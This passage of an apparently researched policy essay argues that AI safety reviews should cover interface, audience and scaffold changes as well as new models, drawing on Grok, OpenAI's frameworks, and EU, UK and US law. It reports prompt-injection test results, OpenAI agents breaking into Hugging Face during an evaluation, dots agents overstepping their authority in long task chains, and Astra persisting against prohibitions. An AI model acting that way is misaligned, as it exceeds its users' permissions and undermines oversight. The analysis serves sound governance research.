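Designers can also change an interface to reduce risk. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude. A small label under the reply warns of problems such as overconfidence, flattery or a possibly invented fact. The user can click the label for an explanation or ignore it.

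In a two-week study, 45 frequent users carried on as usual with the extension installed. It checked replies silently in the first week and displayed its warnings in the second. It flagged about 43% of replies in the first week and 44% in the second, mostly for minor problems.

Of the 45 participants, 44 agreed that it had made them more aware of possible harms. On average, they rated chatbots as correct slightly less often than before, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed.

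Participants' logged behavior changed much less. After a flagged reply, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible. The difference between the two weeks was not statistically significant. With the warnings visible, people challenged or corrected the chatbot more often but asked for sources less often.

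Some answers suggested that the extension may have made participants less cautious. Participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, and one said the extension made them more comfortable trusting replies it had not flagged. That trust may be misplaced, because in the researchers' test the checker agreed with a human about whether a conversation contained a problem 75% of the time.

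The study had no control group, so we cannot separate the effect of the warnings from other changes between the two weeks. Of the 134 people who were eligible, 45 managed to install the extension and complete both weeks, and people that willing to try a safety tool may respond to it better than most. Still, participants' feelings contrasted with their behavior, which is a good reason not to judge a warning by a satisfaction survey.

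### From small studies to millions of users

The best-supported of these effects is that people often get less out of a model than it is capable of. Bean and colleagues found this in a large randomised sample, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues found something similar with other models and tasks. There is also good evidence that a model's answers differ between a chat page and an API, but the direction of the difference depends on the model, the questions and whether search is on. There is only weak evidence that voice reduces loneliness or that warnings make people check more.

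None of these studies measured diffusion. Researchers recruited the participants, usually paid them and gave them the tool, which removed most of the effort that keeps people from adopting a tool in the threshold model. Participants also worked separately, so they could not copy one another as people did in Grok's public replies. A staged rollout by city or school could capture the effects of both effort and copying, but none of the studies used one.

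Small average effects can matter a great deal at ChatGPT's scale if they are real, but that scale also multiplies any error in the estimates. On SafetyBench without search, the chat page was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the API. If each of 1.2 billion weekly users asked one such question a week, that difference would mean about 31 million more wrong answers. With search on, the chat page was 3.8 points more accurate, which would mean about 46 million fewer wrong answers.

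A study can miss rare harms entirely. Suppose a new voice mode seriously harmed one user in 10,000. A trial with 981 people would have only about a 9% chance of including even one case, but the same rate among 1.2 billion users would mean 120,000 people harmed. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use during their trial and saw none, which is reassuring about common problems but provides almost no evidence about harms this rare.

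## Which changes trigger a safety review today

Under company policies and laws written for advanced AI, the trigger for a new safety assessment is usually the release of a new or substantially changed model. Some of these rules also cover changes in how a company offers an existing model, but mostly where the change could contribute to a catastrophe. European and British laws on online platforms instead require an assessment before certain changes to a service, whether or not the model behind it is new. Regulators are now applying these laws to Grok on X.

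### OpenAI's review of early applications

In the GPT-3 period, OpenAI reviewed products as well as models. Developers could experiment through the API, but they needed the company's approval before releasing an application to the public. OpenAI's guidelines allowed some uses and restricted others, even though every customer used the same few models. The guidelines generally ruled out open-ended chatbots.

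Project December tested that rule. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, built a website where people could create a chatbot with whatever personality they described. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported on a man who had used it to simulate conversations with his dead fiancée. OpenAI wanted Rohrer to add content filters and tools to monitor conversations. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access that September, as The Register reported.

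On 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications, according to the change log of its usage policies. It would instead use automated and manual monitoring to look for violations. Monitoring can cover far more products than individual approval, but it finds problems only after people have started using a product. Three weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot.

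### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest company rule on packaging changes. The policy tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research so much that people lose track of the risks. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing safeguards report covers the risk.

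OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples of such changes are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the model's weights and adding "significant new features".

The review then has four main steps:

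1. OpenAI runs automated tests of the model's dangerous abilities and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, considers whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, including outside ones.
3. If the model has crossed one, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report on how this deployment could cause severe harm and how well its protections work.
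4. The group recommends whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Tools and scaffolds enter the review at the testing stage. OpenAI commits to testing models with the best scaffolds available, and it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because people may later build better scaffolds. It also promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". But the framework sets no deadline for reassessment, and a new scaffold from someone else, such as OpenClaw, does not automatically trigger a new review.

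OpenAI's framework does not list a larger audience or a place inside a familiar app as a trigger, though OpenAI could count either as a change in deployment conditions. The framework gives it grounds to do so. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be "net new", which includes harm that was already possible but not at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same kind of person. The lower of its two thresholds for biological weapons also concerns how much a model helps novices. An interface that gave beginners help that only experts could previously get from the model would therefore matter a great deal.

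Most harms from packaging changes are too small for this framework. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a similar policy had governed Grok, the sexualised images on X would not have counted as severe. An agent that forwards someone's bank statement to a thief would not meet the definition either. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other safety work, and in 2025 it moved political persuasion out of the framework because that risk did not fit the criteria.

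OpenAI also judges for itself whether a change is significant. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. A feature the company sees as minor may therefore never reach the formal process, and outsiders may have no way to know that anyone considered it.

The April 2025 version still seems to be in force, as OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to revise the framework to pay more attention to training and to the environments in which models operate. But *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two weeks later, applies the existing thresholds, and the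 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from mid-November, still includes a preparedness assessment.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied their reviews more closely to improvements in the model. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, as measured by a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. It also called for one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

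A better scaffold could count towards those six months, but a new audience or a simpler interface would not. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that relies more on regular risk reports, due every three to six months. A regular report can cover changes that no one thought important enough for a special review, but it can also arrive months after a product launch, which would have been far too late for the surge of images on X.

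The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another if a later version of the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company also tries to test models with suitable scaffolding, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. A tool that gave the model a new ability might therefore prompt a review, but moving the same assistant into a more popular app probably would not.

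METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies commonly set out when they must run evaluations, for example during training and before and after deployment. These are stages in the life of a model, and a product built on it can change many times after deployment.

### Reviews of products built on existing models

OpenAI's practice has gone further than the wording of its framework. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with major releases, include both tests of the model by itself and product-level evaluations, which test the system as people use it.

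OpenAI's *Deep research system card* describes extra tests for a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI examined the added risks of browsing and trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages. It first released the tool to a limited group of paying users, then did more testing before giving more people access.

ChatGPT Agent brought a wider set of tools to more people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) names "broader user reach and terminal access" as new risks. The terminal let the agent run code. Several of the protections changed the product rather than the model. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract stored information about the user. It also restricted what the terminal could fetch from the internet. When the agent was working in an email or bank account, it paused if the user stopped watching.

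The product tests also revealed weaknesses that the ordinary safety tests did not. On the ordinary tests, ChatGPT Agent roughly matched or outperformed o3, an earlier OpenAI model. But in a product test where hidden instructions told the agent to find private data, it resisted 67% of attacks, compared with 75% for Operator, the earlier browser agent, running on o3. It also refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts (89% compared with 98%), but was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser (95% compared with 89%). These figures exclude the finished product's monitors and confirmation requests, so they overstate the danger to users.

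OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability for biological and chemical risks, which activated stronger safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold and called the decision precautionary. An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, found that the agent performed similarly to models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI therefore activated the stronger safeguards for a new product even though the tests showed no clear jump in ability. Since OpenAI had also trained a new model for the agent, its framework would have required a review anyway.

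Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, are a clearer example because OpenAI launched them on a model it had already released. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added an appendix about dots on 29 September. It kept the model's existing ratings for biological and cyber capability, but reviewed the effect of running the model in a new scaffold, for long periods, with access to people's email and other accounts.

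In one test, OpenAI sent each simulated dot 500 emails, including 166 attacks, and no attack succeeded in 100 runs. However, 100 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 3% per run, and real attackers may be more inventive than the model that wrote the emails. Human testers found problems with how dots handled private information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask its user and repeated some of the tests. It launched with some known vulnerabilities remaining because it considered them hard to exploit.

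OpenAI also compared dots with Codex, using the same GPT-6 Astra model in both. Severe misbehaviour in simulated workplaces was similarly rare in both products, occurring in 0.84% of cases in dots. A filter for high-risk cyber requests blocked 87.5% of them in dots and 85% in the comparison setup.

OpenAI found a problem in longer sequences of work that a single-task test could easily miss. It gave a dot an initial task, a series of related tasks and a final task, and changed what the dot was allowed to do along the way. Dots moderately overstepped their authority, for example by carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% with ten. No case was severe, and OpenAI notes that the same thing can happen in long Codex sessions.

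Another weakness came from the model itself. When a warning prohibited an action, Astra kept trying in 15% to 17% of runs, whether its simulated deadline was four minutes or a year away. Comparisons like this help distinguish the risks a packaging change creates from those it passes on to more people.

A Safeguards Report for dots then went to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership approved the launch. Much of the testing concerned leaked emails and unwanted purchases, which are far below the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI evidently thought these risks worth checking, but it carried out the review itself and published only a summary of the Safeguards Report. The dots review does not oblige OpenAI or any competitor to do the same for the next product.

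### Laws on advanced AI models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computational operations.

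The trigger in SB 53 refers to the model, so further training could clearly count as a substantial modification, but a new chat page or a lower price probably could not. Scaffolds are harder to classify because they can add abilities. SB 53 leaves much of this to large developers, each of which must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to report.

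Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, for this purpose rather than its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the older policy as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's explicit promise to review significant changes in deployment conditions is in the older document, so breaking that promise might not by itself violate SB 53.

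The legal definition of catastrophe is broader than OpenAI's own, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The legal definition still excludes harms such as harassment and loss of privacy when they affect many people in separate incidents.

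Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53, and it uses a similar trigger. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duties in December 2026.

The EU's AI Act gives more weight to how people use a model. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from a model's development, release and use. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet this duty, which applies whether or not they sign the code. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

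Under the code, a company must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. OpenAI's governance framework gives three examples of how this could happen: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, or "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase the model's risk. The third could cover an agent product like dots, or a chatbot's move into a popular messaging app, even if the weights don't change. OpenAI limits this commitment to models subject to the EU Act.

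A regular six-month check is less likely to catch such a change. Every six months, OpenAI will consider whether to update the report on its most capable models, but it will treat an update as unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed. If a new button made an existing ability ten times more widely used, but OpenAI considered the ability itself unchanged, the check would not require an update. Someone would have to recognise separately that wider use had increased the risk.

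The code also calls for lighter tests at intermediate points. The points it suggests include changes in "user access" and "affordances", Sharkey and colleagues' term for the resources and opportunities available to a system. OpenAI's own examples are less specific. They are an updated model and a reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. The second could include a packaging change if the company recognised the risk in time.

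As with the American laws, the duty covers only certain kinds of harm. The systemic risks OpenAI lists are cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. For manipulation, such as influence campaigns, OpenAI thinks that monitoring a system after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. That is reasonable because this harm depends on who uses the model and for what, but it means the check comes after the launch.

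The AI Act has a separate trigger for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, a provider will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which can include a change in the system's intended purpose. A company that turned a general document assistant into a recruitment tool could therefore face new duties even if the model stayed the same. Ordinary chatbots and image editors are not usually classed as high-risk.

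### The duty to assess new features on platforms

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their systemic risks every year and before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 42 requires them to send reports of these assessments to the regulators. The duty to assess applies to the service, so the age of the underlying model does not matter. A button, a default setting or a chatbot's place in a feed can all be functions.

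The risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) are also much closer to what happened on X. They are illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. On 26 January, the day it published this list, the Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced these risks when it added Grok's functions to its service in the EU.

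As part of the case, the Commission is investigating whether X carried out an ad hoc risk assessment of those functions, and sent the Commission the report, "prior to their deployment". This is close to a direct test of whether the law covers a packaging change, because X could have broken the duty to assess and report first even if Grok's model had not changed for months.

The case may depend on which function counts. X added Grok's image features in stages, with a public reply account, a menu that few people noticed and then a visible edit button. X might argue that no single step seemed likely to have a critical impact at the time. Such impacts are hard to forecast, as the launch of ChatGPT showed. But X would find it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a watchdog had warned xAI about it the previous August.

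Opening proceedings does not mean the Commission has found that X broke the law. Bellissens (2026) notes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the Commission could impose measures if X did not change the platform significantly, or accept commitments from the company. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission does not appear to have announced a final decision on Grok by early December 2026.

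The UK's Online Safety Act has a wider trigger. Section 9 requires a service to assess the risk of illegal content before it makes "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". The duty applies even if the change is unlikely to have a critical impact, and it covers smaller services too. A company still has to decide whether a change is significant, which will sometimes be unclear because new buttons and defaults appear so often.

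Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. The duties it listed included updating the risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service in this case because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. Grok's integration into X was different because users could share the results with one another. Where Grok was offered therefore affected both how far the images spread and whether Ofcom could act.

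By 14 October the investigation had reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X had changed its age checks for pornography, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints. It also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The article cites a Reuters report that Grok had still produced sexualised images when users told it the people shown had not consented.

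It is unclear whether the narrower case will produce a ruling on the duty to assess changes in advance. Ofcom could find that X failed to deal with illegal images and say little about what X should have done before adding the button. A ruling on the duty to assess changes in advance would be more useful to other companies, because it would indicate how large a change must be before they have to assess it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

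The table gives the position in early December 2026, except that the Google DeepMind entry describes its September 2025 version.

| Instrument | What triggers an assessment | Does it cover packaging changes? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model, or a significant change in deployment conditions | Yes, if the change could lead to severe harm that existing reports don't address | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight |
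| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Mainly regular risk reports since February 2026 | Possibly, but a report may come after the launch | Mainly the company |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A new frontier model, or a material gain in a later version | Mainly if the change adds capability | Mainly the company |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not for interface or audience; unclear for scaffolds | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
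| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, for general-purpose models | Release of a model with systemic risk, or a material change in the case for accepting its risks | Yes, if new uses or integrations materially increase systemic risk | European Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | Every year, and before functions likely to have a critical impact | Yes, on very large platforms | European Commission; up to 6% of turnover |
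| UK Online Safety Act | Before any significant change to a service's design or operation | Yes, on services within the Act's scope | Ofcom; up to 10% of revenue or £18 million |

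## Should safety review cover interface changes?

A company can put an old model behind a new button without doing anything that most rules for advanced AI would treat as a reason to test again. The case for changing this has five premises:

1. The expected harm from an AI product depends on how many people try to misuse it as well as on what the model can do.
2. A packaging change can greatly alter how many people try.
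3. Tests of a model by itself do not measure that number.
4. Companies can foresee some of the harm that follows.
5. Reviewing a change before launch can prevent enough harm to justify the cost.

If all five premises are true, some packaging changes need a safety review before launch even though the model's weights stay the same. The premise about cost is the hardest to defend, and which changes deserve a review depends largely on it.

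### Expected harm

The first premise can be written as a product of four terms, each measured over the same period:

Expected harm = people with access × share who attempt misuse × success rate × harm per success

This version assumes one attempt per person. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) count attackers and attempts per attacker separately in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In their models of nine kinds of cyberattack, AI increased harm by raising the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, and none of the four was the main cause. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but the pattern suggests that testing only the success rate would miss much of the risk.

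The terms can change a lot, and in different directions. Suppose a company sells an image-editing model to developers, then adds it, with better filters, to a popular messaging app as an edit button. The relevant misuse is making a sexual image of a real person without their consent.

| Over one month | Developer tool | Edit button |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 20,000 | 50 million |
| Share who attempt misuse | 0.5% | 0.1% |
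| Success rate | 40% | 10% |
| Harmful images | 40 | 5,000 |

The app's users are less likely to misuse the model, and the filters stop more of those who try. A test of the success rate would show the product had become four times safer. The number of harmful images still rises 125-fold, because 2,500 times as many people have access. To keep the total at 40, the filters would have to stop all but 0.08% of attempts. If the app also posts each image where the victim's friends will see it, and this doubles the harm per image, expected harm rises 250-fold.

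Critics can fairly object that some of these people would have made the images anyway with another tool, so a review should count only the additional harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for cyberattacks by subtracting the harm expected without AI. In Grok's case, switching from other tools could explain only a small share of the images. If everyone on the five rival websites in Genevieve Oh's count, which Fortune also reported, had moved to Grok and kept up the same pace, they would have made about 6% of its sexualised images. Oh's comparison leaves out people who used private software, so the true share could be higher.

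### Access and the number of attempts

There is good evidence that packaging can change the number of attempts, though it seldom shows by how much. Grok's paywall sharply cut the number of images, and at first it changed only who could use the reply account. Solaiman and colleagues give other examples of interfaces that helped people with little technical skill do harm, including deepfake apps that minors used against other minors. They also note that the cost of generating large amounts of material can deter malicious users. A price cut can therefore remove a safeguard that nobody had recognized.

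Misuse attempts can increase even if convenience mostly attracts harmless people, as it probably does. For that reason, the share of users who attempt misuse falls to a fifth of its earlier level in the example. But the number of attempts stays constant only if that share falls as fast as the audience grows. When a product goes from thousands of users to tens of millions, the share would have to fall by a factor of thousands.

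The terms also affect one another. A simpler interface may help beginners succeed more often, but it may also lower the average success rate by attracting people who give up after one refusal. A company therefore cannot safely multiply its developer tool's success rate by the app's user count.

### What each kind of evaluation measures

Kempermann and colleagues point out that most safety evaluations test a model's responses to isolated prompts, without considering the interface or how people use it. These tests mainly measure the success rate.

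| Evaluation | People with access | Share who attempt misuse | Success rate | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level evaluation | No | No | Yes, for the testers' requests | Partly, from how dangerous the outputs are |
| Product-level evaluation | No, though the company can estimate it | No | Yes, with the product's filters and tools | Partly, including who will see the outputs |
| Study with recruited users | No | Rarely, since participants know someone is watching | Yes, for ordinary users | Rarely |
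| Staged release | Yes | Yes, among early users | Yes | Partly, from complaints and reports |
| Monitoring after launch | Yes | Yes, if the company detects the attempts | Yes | Partly, once the harm has happened |

Even a detailed analysis of misuse can leave out the effect of packaging. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates the yearly risk that an AI assistant helps novices do something dangerous. It models how much time they invest and how hard the safeguards are to get past, but it assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. That assumption is reasonable for comparing safeguards on one product, but it would make the estimate wrong for a launch that led ten times as many people to try.

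Some developers would object that they already take deployment into account. One company, whose framework is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises to test its model with the tools and scaffolding that an attacker might use. This gives a more realistic success rate than testing the bare model, but it doesn't estimate how many people will try. The company also typically repeats its evaluations near or at the end of training, which may be long before anyone designs the product.

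### Whether safety is a property of a model

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more radical argument that whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to a malicious page. The sender can ask the model for the message without mentioning the link. The model could reliably prevent this only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block many innocent requests.

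They conclude that defences against misuse must mostly lie outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also want testers to focus on the new things attackers can do, since some misuse of any model is certain. They argue that outside groups should lead this work, because a developer that finds a danger it cannot fix would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

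Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another, then corrected themselves because a model cannot detect whether the person pictured has consented. They added that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write emails.

Grok fits this correction well because, although the model could not know who had consented, refusing to undress anyone in a photograph would have prevented most of the abuse, whichever button people pressed. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the conditions of its use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. His position is more defensible, and it still supports the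 third premise, since someone who tests only the model cannot tell whether the other measures are in place.

### When evidence about a model applies to a product

Repeating every test for each packaging change would be far too expensive. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) of Microsoft offer a way to decide which results a company can keep. The title refers to the false assurance people get when they treat a test result as evidence for claims it doesn't support.

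A model's weakness can carry over to a new product, but the failure rate measured in earlier tests may not apply there. Suppose a company has tested how often hidden instructions mislead its model in a chat window, and now wants to connect the model to employees' email. The earlier result doesn't establish that the new assistant will keep secrets, because the assistant can now read confidential messages and send them to outsiders. But the email system may block messages to outside addresses, which would make some of the model's failures harmless.

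To carry a result over, the company would have to do the following:

- state the exact claim it needs to make about the product;
- list which parts match the tested version and which have changed, including instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and human approvals;
- explain whether each change could affect the way the failure happens;
- name the future changes that would require another test.

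If the two versions differ materially and the company can't give such an explanation, it should retest the changed parts or limit its claim to the version it tested. Palia and colleagues also want approvals to expire when specified parts of the product or its surroundings change. The description includes users and operating conditions, so a new audience could prompt a retest even if the software stayed the same.

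In the invented example, the company could reuse its measurement of the filters if the edit button sent requests through the same ones, but not a claim that misuse was rare, because that claim was based on a different group of people. A team that searches for failures with clever prompts learns only that they can happen. To estimate how often they will happen, it needs a realistic sample of users and requests.

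*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about self-updating AI systems. It recommends that developers test the exact configuration they will deploy, including its memory, tool rules and workflows. The measured differences between chat pages and APIs give this advice some experimental support.

Palia and colleagues base their proposal on professional experience and twelve illustrative products, such as a shopping assistant and a clinical note-taker. Nobody has yet shown that the proposal improves decisions. They warn that it could turn into "compliance theater" if companies earn credit for filling in the form. A company that doesn't want to pay for new tests could write a plausible explanation of why old evidence still applies.

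### Foreseeable and unforeseeable harm

Unusually clear warnings preceded the harms from Grok's image editing. According to Digital Camera World, an investigative report showed in May 2025 that Grok was answering requests such as "remove her clothes" and posting the results publicly. In mid-August, a coalition of fifteen groups asked regulators to act on xAI's new image generator (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”*, 2025).

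At that point the generator was in a separate app with some friction for anyone using real photographs, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). EPIC (2025), a privacy group, noted when it joined the coalition that the "spicy" mode wasn't available for photographs that users uploaded but could still produce nude images resembling particular people. So xAI had reports of the abuse and a partial barrier against it, and could easily have asked what would happen if an edit button appeared on everyone's photographs.

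People can easily overestimate foresight if they look only at warnings that came true. Advocacy groups warn about many products, and nobody seems to have counted how often they are wrong. Forecasts of scale are even less reliable. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change a type of attack, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. OpenAI's staff could not predict ChatGPT's audience to within a factor of ten.

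A reviewer can foresee a kind of harm without predicting its size. If reviewers know that people will try to use a button to undress strangers in images, they have enough reason to test whether it works. If the scale of the harm is uncertain, the company can release the feature to a small group first and measure the misuse. Review would be much less useful for harms nobody had thought of, so the case for reviewing packaging changes is weaker for those harms.

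### The cost of reviewing every change

By its own count, Anthropic launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026, with roughly 2,000 employees (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*). Suppose a full review takes five people two weeks. Thirty reviews would take 300 person-weeks, which is about 70 people working full-time for that month, or 3.5% of the company. The delay could matter more than the salaries, especially if a competitor launches first or the feature helps people who need it.

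Screening would take much less staff time. If someone spent an hour on each change and sent three of the 30 for full review, the work would occupy about seven people. This approach depends on choosing the right three, and a hurried screener may miss the change that matters. Still, the number of launches doesn't justify skipping review altogether, even though it is a reason not to review every change in depth.

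A laboratory can review its own chat app, but it is harder to review the wrappers that thousands of other companies build on its API. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that usually none of the parties can see or control the whole chain. In their example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves recent messages about deadlines, another company's software classifies this as a mental health crisis, and the chatbot responds with a crisis plan while the system files a formal report. Testing each component separately might not reveal this problem.

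This kind of review covers open-weight models even less, since anyone who has downloaded one can build a new interface without telling the developer. A strict rule for hosted products could push the worst users towards private copies. Probably few casual users would follow, because running a private copy takes the effort that kept them from using the capability in the first place.

Another objection is that new rules are pointless while companies ignore the old ones. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had published three annual risk reports under that law without mentioning Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules, such as its new ban on nudification tools, or should vigorously enforce the ones it has.

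She is right that another vague duty would have changed little at X. But part of the failure was that X could decide which services to include in its reports. A rule listing the changes that require an assessment would give X less discretion, provided a regulator checked compliance.

### The gravest dangers

For a danger such as a biological weapon, a single success could be unacceptable, and the size of the audience may matter less than what the model can do. If each of *N* independent attempts has probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

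| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The number of people using a model matters most when the model could help someone build a weapon but any one attempt is unlikely to succeed. If the model can't help at all, more users don't add to this risk, and if it helps reliably, even ten attempts are too dangerous. Even when success is possible but unlikely, a better interface may add few attempts, because people determined to build a weapon would probably put up with a clumsy interface, except for novices who need the better one.

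Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from a model by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public API, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights. Under their central assumptions about cyberattacks, the most capable models they considered would cause less than $1 billion of expected extra harm a year only if restrictions cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public API's. They chose most of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative, but the conclusion that a model may be acceptable for vetted users and unacceptable for the public doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

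However, their lowest alarm depends on capability alone. It goes off when a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network often enough to rule out a true success rate of zero. They would keep this threshold even if all the dollar estimates changed. That makes sense, because waiting for evidence about the audience could delay the alarm until attacks begin.

Product review also comes too late if the danger arises before the product exists. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticises many policy proposals for failing to face the realities of creating powerful AI safely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when they had no customers. Companies should therefore review interfaces in addition to testing models for catastrophic abilities, and should not cut those tests to make room for interface review.

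### The example of over-the-counter medicines

Drug regulators already review changes in how people get a product, even when the product itself stays the same. When a company wants to sell a prescription drug without a prescription, the active ingredient may be identical, but people will choose and take it without a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for evidence that consumers can do this safely, along with data on harm since the drug went on sale. It approves the switch only if it finds that prescription status is "not necessary for the protection of the public health", according to the FDA's *Prescription-to-Nonprescription (Rx-to-OTC) Switches*.

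Health Canada's *Guidance on switching from prescription to non-prescription status* lists four main kinds of study, and the regulator typically asks for one or more of them:

- Label comprehension studies test whether people understand the instructions.
- Self-selection studies test whether people can judge if the drug is right for them.
- Actual use studies follow what people do with it in ordinary conditions.
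- Human factors studies test whether people can handle the product and its packaging correctly.

These studies address the problem that Bean and colleagues found with medical chatbots, where models that did well alone were much less help to the public. A company opening a professional tool to everyone could run similar studies to test whether users understand what an agent may do with their email, and whether someone with an urgent symptom realises that the chatbot isn't enough. It should include people likely to struggle, as an FDA social scientist advised drug companies to do, according to The Tan Sheet's *In Switch Label Studies, FDA Carefully Reads Data On Low-Literacy Consumers*.

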